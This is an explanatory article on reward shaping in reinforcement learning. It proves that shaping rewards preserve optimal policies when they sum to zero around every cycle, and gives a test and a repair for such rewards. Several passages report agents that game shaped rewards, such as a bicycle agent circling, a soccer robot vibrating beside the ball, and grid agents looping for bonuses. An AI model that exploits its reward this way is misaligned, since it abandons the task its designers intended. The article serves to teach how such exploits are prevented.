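# Zero-reward-cycle conditions on shaping functions, and why they are sufficient and necessary for policy invariance

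## What is a shaping reward, and when is the best policy unchanged?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. The task's designer chooses the rewards, and often the obvious choice is to reward only success. An agent can take a very long time to learn a task this way. A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds to guide the agent along the way.

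The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In his lecture *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a dog being trained to fetch its owner's slippers. A trainer who waits for the dog to do the whole task may never have anything to reward. So the trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, later for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Adjusting rewards by hand is less practical with a program, so the designer usually writes the extra reward into the task beforehand.

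The agent then learns to do well at the changed task, and the best behaviour there may be bad in the original task. The agent may even get the most reward by going round in a loop and never finishing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards can never change the best behaviour, and later work on the question builds on this result.

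### The model of a task

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states, S;
- a set of actions, A;
- transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), the chance of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a, s') for each such transition;
- a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

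A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with one more factor of γ for each step of delay:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, while with γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. Discounting also keeps the return finite even on an endless trajectory, since the return is at most c/(1 − γ) if no single reward is larger than c.

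The running example is a small task with three places, A, B and C, in a one-way ring. A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. From C, the agent can also exit to a goal, G. It earns 5 for reaching G and 0 for every other move. It has only one possible move at A and at B, so its only choice is at C, where it can exit to G or go round again.

Take γ = 0.9 and start at A. Going straight to the goal takes three moves, with rewards 0, 0 and 5, so the return is

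0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.05.

An agent that makes one full lap before leaving gets the same reward of 5 three moves later, so its return is about 2.95. An agent that never leaves gets a return of 0.

### Values and the Bellman equation

When chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories, so we compare policies by their expected returns. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. V∗(s) and Q∗(s, a) are the highest values that any policy can achieve. A policy is optimal if its value equals V∗ in every state. Policies that also depend on the trajectory's history cannot achieve higher values, as Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) recall in *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem*, so we need to consider only policies that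 depend on the current state alone.

The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q∗(s', a') ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s', and the maximum over the actions a' available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s, a) in state s, and a policy is optimal if it only takes actions that reach this maximum. If two actions tie for the maximum, there is more than one optimal policy.

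For the ring with γ = 0.9, working backwards from the goal gives these values:

| Move | Task reward | Q∗ |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.05 |
| B to C | 0 | 4.5 |
| C to G (exit) | 5 | 5 |
| C to A (another lap) | 0 | 3.645 |

The last figure is 0.9 × 4.05, since another lap puts the agent back at A one move later. Leaving is worth 5 and staying is worth 3.645, so the ring has exactly one optimal policy. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two on every visit to C also does worse than one that always leaves, with a value there of about 3.93.

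### Tasks without discounting

With γ = 1, the sum of rewards on an endless trajectory may grow without limit or oscillate forever, and then "the best policy" has no clear meaning. The usual remedy is to represent the end of an episode with an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives no reward. In the ring, G is absorbing.

For undiscounted tasks, the 1999 theorem requires every policy to reach the absorbing state with probability 1 from any state, so that the agent cannot avoid it. Klassen (2016) states this condition in his slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A policy that reaches the absorbing state in this way is called "proper". If all policies are proper, every value is finite and the Bellman equation has a single solution. *On the convergence of optimistic policy iteration for stochastic shortest path problem*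 (Chen, 2018) states this standard result for costs instead of rewards.

The undiscounted ring breaks this condition because an agent can circle forever. Moves from A and B give no reward, so A, B and C must all have the same value, x, and the choice at C requires x to be the larger of 5 and x. The true value is 5, but any number above 5 also satisfies the equation. An agent that believed the value was 7 would turn down the exit for a future reward that never comes.

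A weaker condition can also suffice. Ho and colleagues require only that some proper policy exists and that every improper deterministic policy has a value of minus infinity from at least one state. The ring would meet this condition if each move carried a penalty of 1, because leaving directly from A would return 2, while circling forever would return minus infinity. But this fix depends on the rewards, which shaping changes. A shaping reward of 1 per move would cancel the penalty, and the agent could again circle without losing reward. The stricter condition concerns only the transitions, so it still holds whatever extra reward the designer adds.

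Discounted tasks need no such condition. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes a well-known reduction in which a discounted task is equivalent to an undiscounted one where every move has a probability of 1 − γ of ending the episode. With γ = 0.9, each move in the ring ends the episode one time in ten, though the agent still collects the expected reward for that move. An agent heading straight from A to the goal makes its third move with probability 0.81, and 0.81 × 5 is again 4.05. Even an agent that always chooses another lap will eventually stop, so every policy is proper.

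### The extra reward

A shaping reward is a function F(s, a, s') that adds a positive or negative number to the reward for each transition. The original task, M, becomes a shaped task, M', with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but the reward changes from R to R + F. The agent trains on M', and the designer evaluates the learned policy on M. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term "reward shaping" only for this additive case, not for methods that replace the task reward altogether.

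Under this definition, any policy for M is also a policy for M', so we can compare the two tasks' optimal policies. The definition also implies that a trajectory's return in M' is its return in M plus the return it would have if F were the only reward.

Designers add shaping rewards because rare rewards make learning slow. An agent moving at random in a ring of three places soon finds the exit. But a robot arm might earn a reward only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in the right place, a kind of task that Bahrpeyma mentions. Random movements almost never achieve this, so nearly every early attempt earns zero, and the agent can't tell promising attempts from hopeless ones. When a reward does arrive, the agent still has to work out which of its earlier actions helped earn it.

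Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, found that these two difficulties do not slow learning equally. In their mathematical model, an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns a high reward only if it ends very close to a target. When the agent's first attempts end far from the target, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the distance. Under typical starting conditions, it also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of time steps. Late reward had a milder effect. The agent first learned to reach the target and only afterwards straightened its path.

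The model is very simple. The target moves regardless of what the agent does, and the agent learns separate parameters for each time step. Delay could well do more harm in a maze, where one wrong turn changes all the choices that follow. Still, the exponential slowdown is a good reason to give the agent some signal while it is far from success.

Parr lists two goals for F: the shaped task should have the same optimal policy as the original, and it should be easier to solve. According to Bahrpeyma, there are established theoretical results for the first goal, under stated conditions, but much less theory for the second. The conditions on cycles concern the first goal.

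### Two strengths of policy invariance

"The best policy is unchanged" can mean two things:

- **Strong form:** M and M' have the same set of optimal policies.
- **Weak form:** every policy that is optimal in M' is also optimal in M.

The weak form is enough if the goal is to train an agent on M' and use the result, because any optimal policy found in training is also optimal in the original task. But some policies that are optimal in the original task may not be optimal in M'. The literature uses both forms. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting data features by reinforcement learning, reprints the 1999 theorem with the weak form as its guarantee. Klassen's slides add "and vice versa", which makes it the strong form. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), by Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, defines invariance by the strong form.

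The ring has only one optimal policy, so the weak and strong forms always agree there. Suppose instead that C had two exits to the goal, a left door and a right door, each worth 5. Any policy that leaves at once would then be optimal, whichever door it uses. Now let F give a reward of 1 for the left door and 0 otherwise. In the shaped task, the left door is worth 6 and is the only optimal choice. It was also optimal in the original task, so the weak form holds, but the strong form fails because the right door is no longer optimal.

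That success was partly luck. If the task reward for the left door were 4.5 instead of 5, the same F would raise it to 5.5, and the agent would learn to take the worse door. So an F can be harmless for one task reward and harmful for another. A designer who knows the task reward can choose F to suit it. In *Robusta*, the shaping rewards over every undiscounted episode add up to the task's final reward, so each policy's return doubles and the best policy stays the best. But that argument depends on the particular task reward, and a general guarantee has to hold for every R.

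The weak and strong forms are equivalent when the guarantee must hold for every task reward R. Suppose F satisfies the weak form for every R, and let R = −F. The shaped reward R + F is then 0 on every transition, so every policy is optimal in the shaped task. By the weak form, every policy is also optimal under −F. All policies therefore have the same expected return from any given state under −F, and so also under F. Adding F to any other task reward shifts the returns of all policies from a given state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change and the strong form holds.

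In a closely related result, Jenner and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent when each must hold across all the tasks that a given set of possible transitions allows: F preserves the set of optimal policies, F preserves the ranking of all policies, and every policy is optimal when F is the only reward. The third is often the easiest to check because it involves only F.

The 1999 theorem shows that this guarantee holds for only one form of F, which is built from a number assigned to each state. For an F of any other form, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which every policy that is optimal in the shaped task is suboptimal in the original.

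## Why must shaping rewards sum to zero around every cycle?

The best-known failures of shaping come from rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly. Two such cases from the late 1990s led Ng, Harada and Russell to their condition, and agents still fail this way.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing half in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, the lean's first and second derivatives, and the handlebars' angle and turning speed. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a punishment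 for falling over. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

Riding to a goal is harder to learn this way, because a wobbling bicycle will hardly ever reach a distant point by chance. So Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not punish driving away from it. According to their account, which Klassen quotes, the agent kept riding round its starting point in loops 20 to 50 metres in radius. On such a circle, the bicycle heads towards a distant goal for half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent earned the bonus on one half and lost nothing on the other, so every lap paid. (Parr tells the story with a bonus for balancing, but the original passage is about progress towards the goal.)

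David Andre and Astro Teller told Ng, Harada and Russell about a soccer robot they had rewarded for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot stayed next to the ball and "vibrated", touching it as often as it could, and never tried to score. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, describes this as toggling between two states, touching the ball and not touching it, which is a cycle of two steps.

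The scoring in *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) shows one defence against the problem, although the paper does not mention the vibrating robot. Its players are programs bred by simulated evolution, with a score for each whole game. Players got some credit for approaching and kicking the ball, but Andre and Teller scaled each scored item to outweigh all the lesser items combined. However much a player kicked the ball, it could earn only about a hundredth of the credit for one goal. This works if the designer knows how much reward the real objective gives and can cap the total bonus.

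### Recent cases

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had language models write shaping rewards as code. In one task, an agent on a small grid has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

Their remedy was to train briefly on each function, flag any case where the agent collected a lot of reward but rarely succeeded, and ask the model for a revision. Success on this task rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. But the flag could also misfire. In a three-run test on another task, average success rose from 71% to 100% when they turned it off. A rule that a designer can check before training would be more dependable.

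Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, deliberately repeated the bicycle experiment's reward design. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid, through a gap in a wall in one task and through a gap in a strip of lava in the other. It received a bonus for each step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, and no penalty for steps that increased it. The agent did not learn its task in any of the 20 training runs, and after training it looped in almost every episode.

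| Reward during training | Final success, wall | Final success, lava |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 100% | 76% |
| Bonus for approaching, no charge for retreating | 0% | 0% |
| Bonus for approaching, charge for retreating | 97% | 61% |

The last two rows use the same distances, so the distance signal alone cannot explain the collapse. The agents failed when retreating was free.

An episode lasted at most 324 steps. Agents that ran out of time had collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, while the reward for finishing the task was at most 1. Stepping back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and yields a bonus of at most 0.118, so doing this for a whole episode would yield only about 6.4. The agents had evidently found longer loops, which waste fewer actions on turning. They also walked into the lava in only 8% of early training episodes, compared with 23%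 without the bonus, presumably because dying would have stopped them from collecting more bonuses.

The same thing happens gradually in a simpler version of the bicycle problem. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues placed an agent in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner, and gave it a reward of 1 for every move right or down. The agent's performance, averaged over 50 runs, got worse with practice as it learned that it could collect more reward by circling than by reaching the goal.

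### When a lap adds reward

The ring of A, B and C shows why looping increases the return in these shaped tasks. Suppose γ = 1 and, as in the bicycle task, the agent gets a bonus for moving closer to the exit. The bonus is 1 for A to B, 1 for B to C, and 0 for C to A and for the exit. Going straight from A to the goal then returns 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. Each lap adds 2, so completing n laps before going to the goal returns 2n + 7.

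| Laps before leaving | Return in the original task | Return in the shaped task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 27 |
| 100 | 5 | 207 |

Each additional lap adds 2 to the return, so no number of laps is best. A policy that looks only at the current state can't count laps, but it can leave C with some probability p on each visit. It then makes (1 − p)/p extra laps on average, so its expected return is 7 + 2(1 − p)/p. This equals 9 for p = 1/2, 25 for p = 1/10 and 205 for p = 1/100. The return grows without limit as p approaches 0, so the shaped task has no best policy.

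A smaller bonus has the same problem. If the bonus is 0.01 per move instead of 1, an agent that completes n laps and then exits gets a return of 0.02n + 5.02, which still has no maximum.

Another common suggestion, giving the bonus only to agents that finish, would still let an agent gain by delaying its exit. Every agent in the table finishes, so their returns would not change. The restriction does remove the reward for never finishing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends it for agents that fill in web forms, because a model that earns points for each field may fill in fields over and over and never submit the form.

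A penalty for each move can offset the bonus, but only if it is large enough. In an example from Klassen, every ordinary move has a reward of −1 and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 to each ordinary move in the right direction raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still gives −1. Each round trip therefore earns 1, and enough round trips will earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

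The undiscounted ring lets an agent circle forever, which the 1999 theorem rules out, but positive sums do harm even when every episode ends. Suppose the agent has a 0.1 probability of breaking down whenever it starts another lap from C, and a breakdown ends the episode with no further reward. In the original task, the agent should then leave C at once, which is worth 5, because leaving after one more lap is worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

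Now add the bonus, and let x be the value at C of never choosing the exit. With probability 0.9 the agent survives the start of the lap, collects 2 and arrives back at C, so

x = 0.9 × (2 + x), which gives x = 18.

The shaped task has a best policy this time, but it is the wrong policy. Never leaving is worth 18 in the shaped task and leaving is worth 5, even though an agent that never leaves earns nothing in the original task.

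A sum much smaller than 2 around the ring can have the same effect. If a lap adds δ in total, taking one more lap is better than leaving immediately whenever the breakdown probability is below δ/(5 + δ). For a sum of 0.01, this means any probability below about 0.2%. A designer who doesn't know the risk in advance can't call any positive sum safe.

A positive sum does less damage in some tasks. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested an agent that had to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible. They gave it a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Looping for reward wasn't a great problem there, since the aim was to keep going anyway. But a policy that held the pole perfectly upright would have been optimal in the original task and not in the shaped one, because it would never have received the bonus.

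### When a lap subtracts reward

A penalty for going back can stop the agent from circling to collect shaping rewards. But if the penalty is too large, the shaping rewards around the loop sum to a negative number, and the agent may avoid a loop that is worth repeating. Many tasks contain such loops. For example, a delivery robot has to return to the depot after each round.

Suppose the same ring has a 0.1 risk of breakdown but no bonuses, and the task itself pays 1 for each move from A to B. The value x at C of never leaving satisfies x = 0.9 × (1 + x), so it is 9, and circling is better than taking the exit for 5. If a designer who regards circling as a fault adds a shaping reward of −1 for the move from C to A, each completed lap earns a total of 0. The value of never leaving falls to 0, and the best policy in the shaped task is to leave at once. An agent trained on the shaped task earns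 5 from C in the original task when it could have earned 9.

Language models also write penalties of this kind. Wang and colleagues studied reward functions, some of which may penalise stagnation, and point out that such functions do not guarantee policy invariance.

A small negative sum can also change the best policy. If the shaping rewards on a lap add up to −δ, consider a task that gives a reward of δ/2 per lap. With shaping, each lap loses δ/2 instead. When the risk of breakdown is low enough, the best policy is to circle in the original task and to leave in the shaped one. So for any nonzero sum, there is a task in which the shaping reward changes the best policy.

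### Exactly zero, around every cycle

The resulting condition, as Parr states it for undiscounted tasks, is that the shaping rewards must add up to zero over every sequence of transitions that starts and ends in the same state. Discounted tasks need a different version of this condition.

In the ring, a shaping reward of −2 for the move from C to A brings the total for each lap to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The agent then gets a return of 7 however many laps it makes before exiting, just as it got 5 without shaping. It still earns a bonus for each step towards the exit. As Bahrpeyma notes, single transitions in a cycle may have positive shaping rewards as long as the whole cycle gives no net gain.

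In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) call rewards "loop-neutral" if they sum to zero around every closed sequence. They trained agents on visual tasks with several subgoals and measured progress as the share of subgoals completed. If an agent receives its current progress as a reward at every step, then once it has completed a subgoal it is rewarded even when nothing changes. Staying put is then a one-step cycle whose rewards sum to more than zero.

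Suppose an agent has five steps to complete five subgoals, and its reward at each step is the fraction completed so far. An agent that completes four subgoals in the first step and then waits earns 5 × 0.8 = 4. An agent that completes one subgoal per step and finishes the task earns only 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 3. Rewarding changes in progress removes the advantage of waiting. In one set of experiments, it raised the share of fully completed tasks by 3.2 percentage points.

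Two-step cycles are easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues cite a bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key as a typical hand-written shaping reward. In the grid worlds they used, an agent can also drop what it is carrying. It can therefore collect reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, unless dropping the key gives a reward of −0.2 or the agent can earn the bonus only once.

A cycle must return the agent to the same state, not just the same place. An agent that leaves a room, fetches a key and comes back is in a new state, because it now has the key. The shaping rewards along that route can sum to any number. If the agent then puts the key back and returns to the room, it is in its original state again, and the shaping rewards over the whole trip must sum to zero.

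The condition must also cover cycles that the current environment does not contain. Two one-way doors from room C to room D form no cycle, but a shaping reward of 1 for the left door alone could still make an agent take the worse door. If another environment also has a move from D back to C, with a shaping reward of x, the shaping rewards sum to 1 + x for the round trip through the left door and x for the one through the right door. These sums cannot both be zero. To preserve the best policy in every environment with the same states and actions, a designer has to make the shaping rewards sum to zero around every cycle possible in any of those environments.

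## What form must a shaping reward with zero-sum cycles take?

A designer can't check every cycle one at a time. Take a task with ten states in which the agent can move from any state to any other. It has only 90 possible moves, but more than 1.1 million cycles that visit no state twice. Fortunately, a simple formula describes the shaping rewards that pass. When γ = 1 and the agent can get from every state to every other, the shaping rewards sum to zero around every cycle if and only if

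F(s, a, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s).

The potential Φ gives each state a number, like height on a map. The shaping reward F is the change in Φ from one state to the next, so it sums to zero around any cycle.

If we leave out the exit, the ring's zero-sum bonuses of 1, 1 and −2 come from the potentials Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(C) = 2. The bonus for moving from C back to A is −2 because the move lowers the potential from 2 to 0. Bonuses of 0.2 for picking up a key and −0.2 for dropping it also come from a potential, which is 0.2 in states where the agent holds the key and 0 elsewhere.

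### From a potential to zero-sum cycles

Suppose F has this form. Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the shaping rewards then sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

When the differences Φ(s') − Φ(s) are added along a path, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. A cycle starts and ends in the same state, so its total is 0. Parr points out that the potential form therefore meets the cycle condition when γ = 1. Jenner and colleagues call the difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) an undiscounted gradient, by analogy with the slope of a landscape.

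This half of the proof works for any task, but the converse requires strong connectivity, meaning that every state can be reached from every other.

### From zero-sum cycles to a potential

Now suppose only that F sums to zero around every cycle. The formula for F doesn't include the action, so we must first show that F doesn't depend on it.

Let a and b be two actions that can both take the agent from s to s'. By strong connectivity, there is some path from s' back to s. Call the sum of F along it x. Taking action a and then the return path completes a cycle, and so does taking action b and then the same return path. Hence

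F(s, a, s') + x = 0 and F(s, b, s') + x = 0,

so F(s, a, s') = F(s, b, s'). This is why a bonus for only one of two doors between the same rooms must fail. From here on we can write F(s, s').

The same argument applies to whole paths. If two paths lead from s to t, any path from t back to s completes each of them into a cycle. The shaping rewards around each cycle sum to zero, and both cycles share the return path, so the two paths from s to t have equal sums, even if their lengths differ.

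We can now construct the potential. Fix any state r as a starting point and define Φ(s) as the sum of F along a path from r to s. It doesn't matter which path, since they all have the same sum. For any possible transition from s to s', take a path from r to s and add the transition at the end. The result is a path from r to s', so

Φ(s') = Φ(s) + F(s, s'),

which rearranges to F(s, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s). That completes the proof.

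*On Spectra of 𝕋-Gain Digraphs* (2026) uses the same construction for graphs whose arrows carry complex numbers of absolute value 1, with multiplication in place of addition. It also gives a diamond-shaped graph in which the converse fails without strong connectivity. State u leads to x and to y, and both of those lead to w. Suppose each move through x has a shaping reward of 1 and each move through y has −1. The graph has no cycles, so the condition holds, but the rewards on the two routes from u to w sum to 2 and −2, and no potential can produce both totals. The exit of the ring also lies on no cycle, so the cycle condition does not restrict its shaping reward.

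### How much choice the potential leaves

F determines Φ only up to a constant. If we start from B instead of A in the ring with bonuses 1, 1 and −2, the potentials become Φ(B) = 0, Φ(C) = 1 and Φ(A) = −1. Each is 1 less than before, and they give the same F.

F determines the potential up to an additive constant. If Φ and Ψ both produce F, then Φ(s') − Φ(s) = Ψ(s') − Ψ(s) for every transition, so Φ − Ψ doesn't change when the agent moves. Since the agent can reach every state, Φ − Ψ is the same everywhere. *Coordinatewise Balanced Covering for Linear Gain Graphs* (2026) gives this argument for undirected graphs whose edges are labelled with bit strings. A designer can therefore set the potential of any one state to 0, and F then determines the rest.

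### When short cycles are enough

To guarantee policy invariance in every environment with the same states and actions, we must treat every transition as possible, including staying in the same state and jumping between distant states. We then only need to check that the shaping reward sums to zero over cycles of one, two and three steps.

The one-step cycles require F(s, a, s) = 0, so staying put must earn nothing. The two-step cycles require F(s, a, s') + F(s', b, s) = 0 for all actions a and b. Changing a alone can't change this sum, so F again ignores the action, and going back must cost exactly what going forward earned. The three-step cycles through a fixed state r require

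F(r, s) + F(s, s') + F(s', r) = 0.

Now let Φ(s) = F(r, s). Since F(s', r) = −F(r, s'), the equation rearranges to

F(s, s') = F(r, s') − F(r, s) = Φ(s') − Φ(s).

So F has the potential form, and every longer cycle automatically sums to zero.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the three-step rule with a market where traders can swap any good for any other. If swapping good i for j and then j for k always yields exactly as much as swapping i for k directly, then one set of prices accounts for all the exchange rates. Exchange rates multiply along a chain of trades, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of a rate therefore corresponds to F, and the logarithm of a price corresponds to Φ.

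When some transitions are missing, checking that short cycles sum to zero does not guarantee that longer ones do. Jiang and colleagues show a network of comparisons in which every triangle is consistent but a loop of six steps is not. The same can happen in a grid world if an agent walks along a corridor of eight squares around a pillar, earning 1 for each clockwise step and −1 for each step the other way. Every closed walk of fewer than eight steps retraces its path and so sums to zero, but a full clockwise lap earns 8.

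### A test for a given shaping reward

The proof also gives a quick way to test any F on a finite transition graph in which every state can reach every other. The graph has a point for each state and an arrow for each possible transition.

1. Pick a starting state and set its potential to 0.
2. Explore outward along the arrows. Whenever an arrow from s leads to a new state s', set Φ(s') = Φ(s) + F(s, a, s').
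3. For every arrow that the search did not use to reach a new state, check whether F(s, a, s') = Φ(s') − Φ(s).

The arrows that led to new states form a spanning tree, which contains exactly one path from the starting state to every other state. If all the remaining arrows pass the check, F has the potential form and every cycle sums to zero.

If an arrow from s to s' fails the test, some cycle has a nonzero sum. One path from the starting state to s' follows the tree, and another follows the tree to s and then takes the failed arrow. These paths have different sums, so if we close both with the same return path to the starting state, at most one of the two cycles can sum to zero.

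The search looks at each arrow once, and the check looks at it at most once more, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. In the task with ten states and 90 moves, the tree uses nine arrows, and checking the other 81 is enough to tell whether all 1.1 million cycles sum to zero. A designer who isn't sure that every state can reach every other can find out by running one more search that follows the arrows backwards from the starting state.

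A larger example is the 20 × 20 grid on which Harutyunyan and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. If we treat the goal as an ordinary square and count only moves between neighbouring squares, the grid has 1,520 arrows, half of them pointing right or down. A search from the top left corner that visits nearer squares first uses 399 arrows and gives each square a potential equal to its distance from that corner. The other 361 arrows pointing right or down pass the check. All 760 arrows pointing left or up fail, because their reward is 0 but the potential changes by −1.

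*Discovering and Balancing Fundamental Cycles in Large Signed Graphs* (Alabandi, Tešić and colleagues, 2021) uses spanning trees for a related problem on graphs whose edges each carry a plus or minus sign. Adding one unused edge to the tree creates one "fundamental" cycle. The algorithm labels the vertices and edges to find all these cycles in linear time and memory, then walks round each cycle to balance it, which takes longer for longer cycles. The test for shaping rewards doesn't need this walk, because Φ already gives the sum along each path in the tree.

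Many tasks have too many states to list, for example when each state is a camera image. The designer can then choose Φ first and calculate F from it, which guarantees that every cycle sums to zero without having to test any.

### Repairing a shaping reward

When F fails the test, one repair is to keep the potentials from the spanning tree and replace F with Φ(s') − Φ(s) everywhere. In the grid, this adds the missing penalty of 1 for each move left or up. The result can depend on which spanning tree was chosen.

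The ring's original bonuses were 1 for A to B, 1 for B to C and 0 for C to A, written (1, 1, 0). A tree that starts at A leaves out the arrow from C to A, so that arrow takes the whole correction and the bonuses become (1, 1, −2). A tree that starts at B leaves out the arrow from A to B, so the bonuses become (−1, 1, 0), which penalizes the agent for moving from A towards the exit.

A more even repair spreads the correction over the cycle. One lap earns 2 in three steps, or 2/3 per step on average. Subtracting 2/3 from each step splits the bonus into two parts:

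(1, 1, 0) = (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) + (1/3, 1/3, −2/3).

The first part is a steady circulation and contains all the reward the agent can earn by going round the cycle. The second part sums to zero around the cycle, with potentials Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1/3 and Φ(C) = 2/3. Keeping only the second part removes the reward for looping but still rewards each step towards C.

To measure how far each repair departs from the designer's bonus, we can add up the squared changes to the three rewards.

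| Shaping reward | A to B | B to C | C to A | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bonus | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair with a tree from A | 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| Repair with a tree from B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Repair with a tree from C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Even repair | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 4/3 |

The even repair is the potential-based reward closest to the original, where closeness is measured by the sum of the squares of the leftovers, F(s, s') − [Φ(s') − Φ(s)]. When Φ minimises this sum, its derivative with respect to each Φ(s) is zero, so the total leftover on the arrows into each state equals the total on the arrows out of it. Every state in the ring has one arrow in and one arrow out, so the leftover is the same on all three arrows. The leftovers add up to 2, so each is 2/3.

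Jenner and colleagues prove that such a split exists for every reward function on a finite transition graph, and that its parts are unique. (They also cover discounted tasks, where the condition on incoming and outgoing arrows includes γ.) The parts are orthogonal, which means that their arrow-by-arrow products add up to zero. In the ring, the sum is 2/3 × (1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3) = 0.

The closest potential-based reward depends on how the transitions are weighted. Jenner and colleagues let each transition have its own positive weight. If the two forward moves in the ring have a weight of 10 and the move from C to A has a weight of 1, the closest potential-based reward becomes (5/6, 5/6, −5/3). Larger weights on the forward moves bring it closer to (1, 1, −2). The designer could also multiply (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) by 3, since scaling keeps the sum at zero.

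Jenner and colleagues use the split mainly to compare reward functions, for which they keep the circulating part. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping have the same circulating part, which is the reward with the smallest squared size that shaping can produce from either one. On the ring, for example, the bonuses (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2) all have a circulating part of 2/3 per step.

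Jiang and colleagues use the undiscounted split to turn pairwise comparisons, such as differences between viewers' ratings of films, into a single ranking. The potential part gives each item a score. The circulating part measures how often preferences form cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They divide the circulating part into one component that appears in triangles and another that appears only in longer loops. The clockwise reward around the pillar belongs entirely to the longer-loop component.

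A ranking can be useful even when its circulating part is large, if nearly all of that part shows up in triangles and little in longer loops. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who cannot agree how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, but who nearly all prefer caviar, foie gras and truffles to any of them. The order within each group is unreliable, but the ranking between the groups is still useful. The designer of a shaping reward, however, has to remove the circulating part completely, because any nonzero cycle sum can do harm in some task.

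### The same mathematics in circuits and shortest paths

Electrical engineers know the cycle condition as Kirchhoff's voltage law, the rule that the voltage differences around any closed loop of a circuit add up to zero. *Random Walks on Graphs*, a textbook chapter, describes this law as equivalent to the existence of a potential at each point of the circuit, unique up to a constant. Engineers set that constant when they choose one point as "ground" and give it a voltage of 0.

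The voltage difference from u to v is always minus the difference from v to u, but a shaping reward can give 1 for going forward and 0 for going back, as the bicycle's did, so its two-step cycles also need checking. Kirchhoff's other law, for currents, has a counterpart in the circulating part of the split. Under that law, as much current flows into each point as flows out, except at the battery's terminals.

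Computer scientists use potentials to find shortest paths. In a graph such as a road network, each edge has a weight, and the length of a path is the sum of its edges' weights. Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths quickly, but it requires that no weight is negative. *Johnson's Algorithm*, a lecture by Demaine, Ku and Solomon from an MIT course, explains how to remove negative weights without changing which paths are shortest.

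Adding the same number to every edge to remove negative weights doesn't work, because it favours paths with fewer edges. Suppose one route has three edges of weight 1 and another has a single edge of weight 4. The first route is shorter, at 3 against 4. If we add 2 to every edge to remove a weight of −2 elsewhere in the graph, the totals become 9 and 6, which makes the second route shorter.

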